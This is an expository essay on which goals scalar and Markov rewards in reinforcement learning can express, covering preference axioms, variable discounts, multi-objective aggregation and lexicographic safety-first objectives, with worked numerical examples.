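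Utility is linear in the probabilities of histories, just as a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure, but linearity over histories is much less restrictive. In the two-state environment, a utility function can assign any numbers to the four possible trajectories, which a Markov reward can't do, as the XOR task showed.

### A scalar reward with a perfect memory

The four axioms already give the history-based scalar reward mentioned in connection with the reward hypothesis. Write $h \cdot t$ for the history $h$ followed by the transition $t$, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. The reward for $t$ after $h$ is then the change in utility that $t$ brings:

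$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

When the rewards along a history are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving only the utility of the whole history. For the XOR task, assigning a utility of 1 to the two trajectories that use each action once and 0 to everything else produces the history-based reward described earlier. A fixed discount factor makes no difference, because the history includes the number of steps so far, so the designer can divide each reward by the discount that will be applied to it.

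The converse also holds. If a designer ranks lotteries by the expected total of any scalar reward, with or without memory, that total is a utility function, so the ranking satisfies all four axioms. Scalar rewards therefore fail to express a preference exactly when it violates at least one of these axioms. The requirement that the taxi keep its average accident rate below a limit violates independence. A lexicographic order violates continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which starts from the same four axioms, is one attempt to build a theory of MDPs for such orders.

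The price is the memory that such a reward needs. With only ten possible transitions, there are already $10^{20}$ histories of length twenty.

### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward needs some regularity in how one step affects the value of what follows. To state this as an axiom, Bowling and colleagues first show that preferences can express differences in strength without numerical utilities. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by the same amount as $C$ is better than $D$. In utilities, $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$. Moving the negative terms across and halving both sides gives indifference between two lotteries, $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 D \sim \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 C$. Lotteries with uneven probabilities can express that one difference is a multiple of another.

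Their new axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, uses this device. It requires each transition $t$ to have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 with the following property. Set $q = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$. Then every pair of lotteries $A$ and $B$ must satisfy

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A,$$

where $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and then $A$. In utilities, the condition is

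$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The simplest case is $\gamma(t) = 1$, where both probabilities are one half. The axiom then requires $\tfrac12(t \cdot h_1) + \tfrac12 h_2 \sim \tfrac12(t \cdot h_2) + \tfrac12 h_1$. Suppose $h_1$ is an excellent concert, $h_2$ is a dull one and $t$ is an hour in a queue. A fair coin decides which concert a person hears, and the person chooses in advance which concert will require queuing. The chance of queuing is one half either way, so the axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two choices. Someone who minds queuing less when the concert is good violates this version of the axiom.

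The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$, both depending only on the transition, for which the utility function obeys

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad u(\text{empty history}) = 0.$$

The first four axioms provide $u$. If we define $r(t)$ as the utility of the history containing only $t$, and apply the fifth axiom with $h$ as one future and the empty history as the other, then $u(t \cdot h) - r(t) = \gamma(t)u(h)$, which is the recursion. Conversely, any utility that obeys the recursion satisfies the fifth axiom, because $r(t)$ cancels when the same step precedes both futures.

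Applying the recursion to a history of three transitions gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. With a constant discount, this is the ordinary return. If $\gamma(t)$ is always 1, it is the sum of the rewards, while a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. The discount is therefore part of the preference, and a designer who picks $\gamma = 0.99$ for convenience has made a claim about the goal.

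Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for recovering the reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms. It sorts all single transitions, and each transition taken twice in a row, from worst to best, and then searches for the break-even probability of each. Under the recursion, a transition taken twice has utility $r(t)(1 + \gamma(t))$, so comparing this with $r(t)$ gives the discount $\gamma(t)$, unless $r(t)$ is zero. The number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of possible transitions, and finding someone who can answer the preference questions would be the harder part in practice.

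### What went wrong in the earlier counterexamples

In the XOR task, let $A$ be taking $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $B$ be taking $a_1$ there. After $a_1$ in $s_0$, $A$ must rank above $B$. Since a preceding step can only multiply their difference in utility by a non-negative factor, $A$ must have the higher utility on its own. After $a_2$ in $s_0$, $B$ must rank above $A$, so by the same reasoning $B$ must have the higher utility. These requirements contradict each other, so the fifth axiom fails. In their explanation, Bowling and colleagues consider only the case where the agent starts with $a_1$, but that case alone is consistent with the axiom, and the contradiction appears only when both starting actions are considered.

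The task with an unreachable state fails for a different reason. It breaks none of the axioms about lotteries. Instead it conflicts with the assumption that the histories a policy produces determine its rank, because it places $\pi_{21}$ above $\pi_{22}$ although their histories are identical. (These are the labels that Abel and colleagues use; one sentence in the later paper swaps them.)

The theorem concerns preferences over all histories, including those that a particular environment never produces. A Markov reward can therefore express some preferences in a given environment even though they violate the fifth axiom. For example, if the agent could only take $a_1$ in $s_0$, the XOR task would reduce to taking $a_2$ in $s_1$, which a Markov reward could express.

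The axiom also depends on whose observations make up the history. In the case Bowling and colleagues call objective, the preferences belong to a designer, who may see more than the agent does and passes rewards to it. If the designer's record at each step includes the agent's previous action, a reward that depends only on the current record can express the XOR task. The agent then receives a reward it couldn't have worked out from its own latest observation.

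### Memorylessness, additivity and variable discounts

Two earlier axiom systems led to similar recursions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add to the four classical axioms a condition called memorylessness, which says that if one future is better than another, it remains better whatever came before. Preferences over futures $h$ are therefore the same after a transition $t$ as they are without it. Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in their zero and unit, so $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)$ for some positive multiplier $m(t)$.

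In a hypothetical example, someone can go to a party or go to bed early the night before a hike. The party is worth 1 but leaves the person so tired that the hike's value is multiplied by 0.1. The early night is worth 0 and has a multiplier of 1. A mountain hike is worth 5 and a forest hike 2. The mountain is better after either evening, so the preference is memoryless. Yet the party followed by the mountain is worth 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, less than the 2 of an early night followed by the forest, although the party and the mountain are each the better option on their own.

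A stronger condition, additivity, rules this out. Under additivity, the past can change neither the order of two futures nor the size of the gap between them, which forces every multiplier to be 1. Ordinary discounting still fits, because a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance of the episode ending at each step. Path-obliviousness is stronger still, because it allows only the starting and final states to matter. It suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where the routine itself is scored.

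| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history | Multiplier on the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Any function of the whole history | None needed |
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)u(h)$ | Any positive number, varying by transition |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$ | From 0 to 1, varying by transition |
| Additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ | Always 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{final state}) - \phi(\text{starting state})$ | Always 1 |

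Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness if the discount may exceed 1. Strictly, the equivalence holds only for positive discounts. A discount of 0 makes all futures after that step equally good, even if one is better than another on its own, which violates memorylessness.

The variable discount goes back to Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, where the objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a policy. Pitis argues that finished trajectories are awkward to compare because, if an agent risked entering a dangerous region but happened to miss it, the trajectory doesn't show how the agent would have behaved there. He adds three axioms to the classical ones. The first requires indifference between policies that produce identical processes, which excludes the unreachable-state task. The second, dynamic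 consistency, requires the ranking of plans just before an action to match the ranking just after it. Under the third, what happens in the very distant future makes a vanishing difference. Together, the axioms give a recursion of the same form, but the discount may exceed 1 at some steps as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

His main example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but never climb up. He also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. If the designer uses a fixed discount of 0.9 and chooses rewards that give the best routes the right values, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20. This reverses their order, and no other fixed discount below 1 corrects it.

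Pitis shows that, for any preference that satisfies his axioms and any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the optimal policy and its values correctly. With that reward, a fixed discount can misrepresent only inferior policies, so it is enough for a designer who only needs the right policy to be optimal, but not for one who needs the whole ordering. The formula for the reward uses the optimal utilities, so a designer has to solve the task before writing the reward down.

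How restrictive a fixed discount is depends partly on whether the end of an episode counts as a change in discount. Ordinary episodic tasks use two discounts, a constant during the episode and 0 at its end. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to objectives that apply the same discount at every step.

Pitis also gives a general method for handling preferences that depend on the past. It groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences over what to do next, then treats each group as a new state. In the XOR task, this splits $s_1$ according to the previous action, as the earlier repair did. But there may be infinitely many groups, even when the original environment has only a few states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes a related approach. It ranks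 plans together with a variable that carries information about the past and is updated at each step, and it requires dynamic consistency given that variable.

### Are the axioms reasonable?

Completeness is the easiest of the classical axioms to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way. Incomparability differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two careers, a small pay rise in one should make them prefer it, but if the careers are incomparable, it needn't.

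Gaps in a preference don't stop a designer from finding a reward, since the reward only has to match the comparisons the preference contains. But the reward also ranks the pairs that nobody compared, and a learner will act on those rankings as readily as on the others. Pitis admits that his own framework has a related difficulty, because there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences over pairs of states and policies, many of which no agent would ever have to choose between.

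The Allais paradox of 1953 is a more concrete objection to independence. People first choose between a certain \$1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. Many take the certain million in the first case and the chance of \$5 million in the second. This pattern violates independence, which requires that a part shared by both options not affect the choice. The two cases differ only in such a part, an 89% chance that brings \$1 million in the first case and nothing in the second.

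The main defence of independence is to imagine that someone has already tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version, heads gives the same prize whatever the person chooses, so only tails matters, and after tails the person should want the better option. Bowling and colleagues isolate a weaker principle that follows from independence, called sequential consistency: the best way to continue after some history shouldn't depend on alternatives that never happened. They consider it much harder to reject, and compare violating it to a familiar inconsistency over time. A person may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but on day 100 take the \$100 instead. A designer has good reason to avoid such a goal, because the agent would later undo its own plans.

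Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways people depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals can satisfy the axioms even when their behaviour doesn't, because people can pursue their goals badly. This accounts for mistakes that people would correct on reflection, but not for someone who understands the Allais choices, sees that they conflict with independence and stands by those choices because certainty matters to them. No scalar reward defined on the prizes alone can express that person's goal.

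### When the agent's own choices are random

Many standard algorithms break independence by adding an entropy bonus to the value of a state, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices over several actions. Suppose two actions are each worth 1. Under independence, choosing between them with equal probability is also worth 1. With a bonus equal to the entropy, it is worth $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69.

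Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes to keep independence for chance events in the environment but not for the agent's own choices, because an agent that is free to choose can still change its mind. The value of a choice includes a bonus for this freedom. Pitis then adds two kinds of condition on choices. First, better actions must be more likely, and better options must never lower the value of a choice. Second, the availability of a third action must not affect the relative probability of two others, and a matching condition applies to values. With at least three actions available, these conditions imply that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value and that the bonus is proportional to entropy.

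The condition about the third action is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, a name that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses for a different condition, the classical independence axiom. It is the proposal's weak point. If a third action is an exact copy of one of the first two, the agent gains no real freedom, yet the value of the choice rises from 1.69 to about 2.10. Pitis accepts that the condition fails for redundant or similar actions, and he calls the matching condition on values a strong assumption. So the proposal gives the entropy bonus a defensible meaning when the actions are distinct, but it doesn't justify the bonus in general.

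### Reward as a language for preferences

Abel and Ho compare reward to a language for expressing preferences. Individual rewards are the words, and discounting, adding and averaging are the grammar that combines them into values. On this reading, the axioms describe which preferences the language can express. A preference that violates one of them may still be rational but need a different language.

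Different reward functions can express the same goal. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a reward for each improvement in training time. On its own, this reward changes the goal, because the runner could collect it forever by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. With a matching penalty for slowing down, the gains and losses cancel over any such loop, and the best behaviour stays the same.

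Languages also differ in how easy they are to use. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Abel and Ho suspect that researchers chose the usual rules for combining rewards partly to keep this calculation simple. Even replacing the discounted total with a long-run average makes values harder to compute.

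## Several objectives combined into one reward

The axioms in the previous section assume that someone already has a single preference. Designers more often start with several quantities they care about, such as an autonomous taxi's earnings, punctuality and energy use, and must combine them into one reward. A multi-objective problem consists of several reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for the same environment and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)$. Skalse and Abate require the rule to rank all policies but put almost no other conditions on it. It may even favour a policy that does worse than the alternative on every objective.

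The rule applies to returns that have already been averaged over runs. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with applying a formula to each run's returns and then averaging the results. The second method gives the expected value of one number per history, so a scalar reward with memory can always express it, which is not guaranteed when the returns are averaged first.

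### Only weighted sums work

Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate concerns rules that some scalar Markov reward reproduces exactly, for all policies. For any such rule, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ such that the reward

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

also reproduces it. The converse is easy. With fixed weights, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, the problem is just ordinary reinforcement learning on the summed reward. So a Markov reward can express a rule only if the rule trades the objectives off at a constant rate, however much of each the agent already gets.

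The proof uses the fact that value is linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose a reward $R$ reproduces the rule's ranking.

1. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the rule ranks them equally, so $R$ must give them the same value.
2. Any shift in the occupancy measure that leaves every $J_i$ unchanged must therefore leave the value under $R$ unchanged too. This holds for small shifts around a policy that takes every action with some probability, because each such shift leads to another policy's occupancy measure. By linearity it then holds for large shifts.
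3. A linear function that can change only when at least one of several other linear functions changes is a weighted sum of them, perhaps plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

To picture step 3, suppose $R_1$ measures how far east a point lies and $R_2$ how far north. Moving straight up changes neither, so $R$ can't depend on height. $R$ is then a linear function of east and north, which is a weighted sum of $R_1$ and $R_2$.

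### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a similar result for groups of people in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that each member of a group, and the group itself, has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the four classical axioms. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is (Pareto indifference). Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), the original proof contained a mistake, and later authors supplied correct proofs. In the reinforcement learning version, the outcomes are trajectories, the separate rewards correspond to the members' utilities, and the single reward corresponds to the group's utility.

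Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) shows that the weights can be chosen to be non-negative if the group never ranks $A$ below $B$ when every member finds $A$ at least as good. Skalse and Abate do not impose this condition, so their weights can be negative.

The paper gives two reasons why its theorem doesn't simply follow from Harsanyi's. Harsanyi assumes a finite number of outcomes, whereas an environment may allow uncountably many trajectories. He also applies Pareto indifference to every lottery over the outcomes, whereas the policies in a given environment produce only some of these lotteries. When lotteries are missing, Pareto indifference may not guarantee that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. Suppose four outcomes give two people utilities of (0, 0),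 (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and no lotteries between them are available. No two outcomes leave both people indifferent, so Pareto indifference doesn't constrain the group's utilities. They could be 0, 1, 1 and 0, which no weighted sum plus a constant can produce.

However, later versions of Harsanyi's theorem close this gap. De Meyer and Mongin's version requires only that the achievable combinations of utilities, including the group's, form a convex set (one that contains all the weighted averages of its points), not that every lottery be available. In a finite MDP, the occupancy measures of all stationary policies form a convex set, and expected returns are linear in them, so this condition holds. Theorem 1 therefore follows from De Meyer and Mongin's version in a couple of lines, though not from Harsanyi's original. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or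 completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) also allows infinite populations and incomplete preferences.

### Balance and thresholds

Max-min and threshold counting are two common rules that the theorem excludes. Max-min ranks policies by their lowest expected return on any objective, which suits a designer who wants no objective neglected. Threshold counting, which Skalse and Abate call MaxSat, sets a threshold $c_i$ for each objective and ranks policies by how many of the conditions $J_i(\pi) \geq c_i$ they meet.

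Suppose a robot has one free hour and can spend it helping either of two people. There is one reward for each person, which is 1 if the robot helps that person and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | $J_1$, $J_2$ | Max-min score | Thresholds met, both at 0.5 | Thresholds met, both at 0.6 | Weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help the first person | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_1$ |
| Help the second person | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2$ |
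| Toss a fair coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | $(w_1 + w_2)/2$ |

Max-min ranks the coin toss first, but the coin toss's weighted value is the average of the other two's, so it can't exceed both, whatever the weights. By Theorem 1, therefore, no Markov reward expresses max-min here.

This failure comes from the restriction to a scalar reward, as with any preference for a mixture over its parts, so a history-based reward would not help. Skalse and Abate suggest a different intuition, that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, so the agent may need memory. That is misleading for a rule about expected returns, because a stationary policy that randomises can match the expected returns of any policy with memory, and the coin toss in the example needs no memory. The failure also depends on averaging each return over runs before taking the lowest.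 In any single run the coin-tosser helps only one person, so all three policies would score 0 if the designer took the lowest return in each run.

Weights still have a use in solving max-min problems. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the weights that make the best achievable weighted value as small as possible, which is a convex optimisation problem. For the robot, with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the best achievable value is the larger of the two weights. Its minimum is 0.5, at equal weights, which is also the max-min score of the coin toss. But all three policies tie at equal weights, so maximising the weighted reward does not favour the coin toss over the other two.

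A single reward can express max-min if one objective's expected return is never above any of the others, since only that objective then matters. Skalse and Abate give this as the only exception, but there is at least one more. If $R_2 = 2R_1$ and expected returns can be positive or negative, neither objective is always the lowest. The lower of the two returns still rises whenever $J_1$, the expected return of $R_1$, rises, so $R_1$ alone ranks policies correctly.

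No Markov reward expresses threshold counting if some policies meet a threshold and others miss it. A count over $k$ objectives has at most $k+1$ levels, but a linear value passes through infinitely many as a policy changes gradually into one with a different value. If all policies meet the same thresholds, they tie, and a constant reward is enough.

This argument applies even to a single objective, but the failure is mild. The reward $R_1$ ranks every policy that meets its threshold above every policy that misses it, but it also adds distinctions within each group that the designer didn't ask for. The failure is more serious with two thresholds at 0.5, because only the coin toss meets both, and no scalar reward can rank it above the two other policies. With both thresholds at 0.6, the coin toss should come last, but no scalar reward can rank it last either. Skalse and Abate derive similar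 results for lexicographic and constrained objectives, again with degenerate exceptions.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Theorem 1 assumes that all the objectives share a discount factor. If they don't, even their plain sum can be impossible to express as a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted totals for work and play.

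| Plan | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always play | $0.5/(1-0.5)$ | 1.00 |
| Always work | $0.3/(1-0.9)$ | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 3$ | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | $0.75 + 0.81 \times 3$ | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. The environment has only one state, and an MDP always has a stationary optimal policy. A Markov reward therefore can't make "play once, then always work" better than both "always play" and "always work".

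Pitis generalises this into an impossibility theorem. Each objective's preferences, and the combined preferences, must satisfy the four classical axioms and dynamic consistency (today's ranking of tomorrow's plans must still hold tomorrow). The combination must also respect Pareto indifference, give every objective some influence, and work for any set of individual preferences. No method of combining preferences meets all these conditions if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

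The proof compares two plans that start tomorrow. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences in their value on two objectives. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum. If we discount each objective separately and then combine them, the difference seen from today is $w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$. If we combine them first and then apply a single discount $\gamma$, it is $\gamma(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$. These must be equal for every pair of plans. When the plans differ only on the first objective, this requires $\gamma = \gamma_1$. Likewise, $\gamma = \gamma_2$ when they differ only on the second, so both objectives must have the same discount.

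Suppose the procrastinating agent compares two plans for tomorrow, "play once more, then work" and "work". Judged tomorrow, the first plan gains 0.5 on play and loses 0.3 on work relative to the second, a net gain of 0.2. Judged today, it gains 0.25 and loses 0.27, a net loss of 0.02. A single positive discount factor could not cause this reversal, because it would scale the net gain without changing its sign.

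The obstacle is the Markov restriction. The sum of the two discounted totals is a utility function over histories, so a scalar reward with memory can express it. Pitis shows that this memory needs only one extra number per objective, added to the state. Each number starts at 1 and multiplies its objective's weight. At every step, the number is multiplied by $\gamma_i/\gamma$, the objective's discount divided by the combined one. The theory doesn't determine $\gamma$, but one option is the highest individual discount, here 0.9. The number for work then stays at 1, while the number for play is multiplied by 5/9 each step. The reward for playing is 0.5 at the first step, about 0.28 at the second and 0.15 at the third, against a constant 0.3 for working. The agent plays once and then works, as planned. Since the discounts are constant, a step counter would also be enough. If discounts depend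 on states and actions, the extra numbers also depend on the path taken.

The repair lets the preferences of the first moment govern all later ones, a drawback Pitis discusses at length. After ten steps, the reward for playing has fallen to about 0.001, although an agent with the same tastes starting on that day would choose to play. This is awkward if the later steps represent later generations. His compromise, historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back towards their current starting values at each step, so old preferences gradually lose influence. He tries it on a version of the example in which the agent slowly comes to value occasional play. With one setting, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. It is no longer fully consistent over time, but by the first day's standards its plan is worth 3.105, against a maximum of 3.200.

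### When weights are enough

One objection is that a designer who knows how to trade off the objectives can always write down weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) reports that some researchers consider explicit multi-objective models unnecessary for this reason. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise says that a vector of rewards can be collapsed into a scalar once one knows how to combine them.

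The objection is correct when the trade-offs are constant and the objectives share a discount factor. A taxi company that values every minute saved at 50 cents and every unit of energy at 30 cents loses nothing by using one reward. Having many objectives is not a problem in itself. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes the same about an animal's competing drives, and adds that weights that vary with context can be included in the state.

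A weighted sum of objectives can express a trade-off only if the rate of exchange is constant, and for many people it isn't. Someone dividing hours of help between two people may care more about the next hour for whoever has had less. A designer who wants to maximize the smaller of the two totals (max-min) knows the trade-off exactly, but no weights express it.

The objection is stronger if it concerns only the best policy. If the rule always ranks a policy higher when it does better on every objective, some non-negative weights make the top-ranked policy optimal, because the achievable returns form a convex set. But that policy may tie with policies the designer dislikes, as the coin toss does. The right weights can also be hard to find. In the robot example, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead the robot to help only the first person, and swapping them leads it to help only the second. *A Practical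 Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the usual result as trial and error, in which engineers train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again.

Sometimes nobody knows the weights when training starts. The 2014 survey distinguishes tasks where the weights become known only when someone has to use a policy from tasks where people can't state weights but can choose among finished policies. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent with separate rewards can act on its current goal while learning about goals it may have later. These are good reasons to keep the rewards separate during training, but they apply equally when a weighted sum would express the final choice perfectly.

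## Absolute priorities and constraints

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. Designers of safety-critical systems sometimes want to prevent this. They can rank policies lexicographically, so that safety has absolute priority and usefulness only breaks ties, or they can set a limit on risk and maximise usefulness within it. No scalar reward reproduces either rule in full. However, in a finite environment, a scalar reward can make exactly the lexicographically best policies optimal, but it often can't do the same for the best policies within a risk limit.

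### Safety first

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* formalises absolute priority with an outcome $o^\dagger$, say a fatal crash, that is so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it. Under its Safety First axiom, all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and every $\varepsilon > 0$ satisfy

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even if $p$ is the best safe lottery and $q$ the worst, a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash makes $p$ the worse choice.

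This breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose $p$ is better than $q$, and $q$ is better than a crash. Continuity then requires some mixture of $p$ and a crash to be exactly as good as $q$. But every mixture with a positive chance of a crash is worse than $q$, and the only other mixture is $p$ itself, which is better than $q$.

Let $p$ have utility 1, $q$ utility 0 and the crash utility $-M$. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers $p$ to $q$ as long as the risk of a crash is below $1/(M+1)$. With $M = 999{,}999$, it tolerates any risk below one in a million. A larger $M$ lowers the tolerated risk but never to zero. Making $M$ infinite doesn't help, because a one-in-a-million chance of a crash then ties with a certain crash. A reward with memory has the same problem, since the return of each trajectory is still a single number.

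In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom from expected utility theory. He showed that a preference satisfies the remaining axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if lexicographically ordered vectors of utilities represent it. Of two vectors, the one with the larger value at the first entry where they differ ranks higher. The utility of a lottery is still the average of the utilities of its outcomes, entry by entry. With finitely many outcomes, the vectors have finitely many entries. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives such a representation more directly.

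Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries the vectors need. Under Safety First, two are enough if preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity. A safe outcome has utility $(0, u)$, where $u$ is its ordinary utility, and a crash has utility $(-1, 0)$. The first entry of a lottery's utility is therefore minus the probability of a crash. A lottery with a 2% chance of a crash and a 98% chance of gaining 100 has utility $(-0.02, 98)$. A lottery with a 1% chance of a crash and a 99% chance of gaining 1 has utility $(-0.01, 0.99)$, and is better because its first entry is larger.

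### Planning with two numbers

To extend this to sequences of events, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds the memorylessness condition described earlier, modified so that some events can end the episode. The result is a lexicographic MDP, in which rewards are vectors and the agent compares expected returns lexicographically. With a single unsafe outcome, an event $e$ that doesn't end the episode, followed by a future $\tau$, has the two utilities

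$$u_1(e \cdot \tau) = u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e \cdot \tau) = (1 + u_1(\tau))\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau).$$

The term $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future is safe. If a step earns 10 and the risk of a later crash is 20%, the step contributes 8, because a crash cancels whatever the agent earned before it.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates this with a four-step planning problem. Each time the agent leaves a coloured state, it has a 10% chance of disaster, while grey states offer rewards. Starting from the green state, the best policy goes left, where it is safer, and gives up a high reward on the right. Starting from the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right, where the rewards are higher. The agent has to keep track of both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. A route with one risky departure is safe with probability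 0.9 and a route with two is safe with probability 0.81, so the agent takes the first route even if the second offers a thousand times the reward.

A lexicographic MDP, like an ordinary one, has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, and an agent can find it by choosing the best action in each state. The proof removes every action that is not optimal for the first entry of the utility vector. Every policy that uses only the remaining actions is equally good on that entry, so choosing among them is an ordinary MDP problem with the second entry as its reward.

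The published theorem doesn't strictly cover the safety example, because it assumes that every entry has a discount below 1. The safety entry has a discount of exactly 1, since a crash tomorrow is as bad as a crash today. The theorem's conclusion is still true in a finite environment if the second entry has a discount below 1. A policy that always picks an action with the lowest eventual risk of a crash achieves that lowest risk, so the rest of the proof still holds.

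### A large enough penalty

A practical designer might reply that a big enough penalty for crashing has the same effect. In a finite MDP this is correct, at least for the best policy. Let $J_1$ measure safety and $J_2$ usefulness, and use the single reward $wR_1 + R_2$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so among those that differ in safety there is a smallest difference, $\delta$. Let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of $J_2$. Then any weight

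$$w > \frac{B}{\delta}$$

is large enough. Switching from one deterministic policy to a less safe one costs at least $w\delta$ and gains at most $B$, so it lowers the total. If two policies are equally safe, only $J_2$ matters. The weighted reward therefore ranks all deterministic policies lexicographically. A randomised policy is optimal only if its occupancy measure is a mixture of those of optimal deterministic policies, so it can't introduce an optimal policy that the designer would reject.

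Suppose a delivery robot chooses among three roads. Earnings range from 5 to 60, and any two roads have either the same crash risk or risks that differ by 0.001. Any weight on crash risk above 55,000 is therefore enough to make the robot prefer a safer road, whatever the difference in earnings.

| Policy | Crash risk | Earnings | Value at $w = 40{,}000$ | Value at $w = 60{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
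| Motorway | 0.001 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Main road | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Back road | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Motorway on one trip in ten, otherwise main road | 0.0001 | 15 | 11 | 9 |

With a weight of 40,000, the robot takes the motorway. At 60,000 the three roads are in the right order, but the randomised policy in the last row still ranks above the back road, which is perfectly safe. A higher weight doesn't remove this error. At $w = 1{,}050{,}000$, a policy that takes the motorway on fewer than one trip in 200 and the main road otherwise still ranks above always taking the back road.

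Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies, except in trivial cases. These are the cases where every reward after the first one that distinguishes between policies ranks them in the same order as that one, in the reverse order, or all equally. By their weighted-sum theorem, the single reward would have to be a weighted sum of the safety and usefulness rewards. If usefulness has no weight, equally safe policies tie even when one is more useful. If it has a positive weight, some policy outranks a slightly safer one because it is more useful.

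These errors matter mainly if training stops before reaching the optimum, because the learner might then settle on taking the motorway occasionally, which is second-best under the reward.

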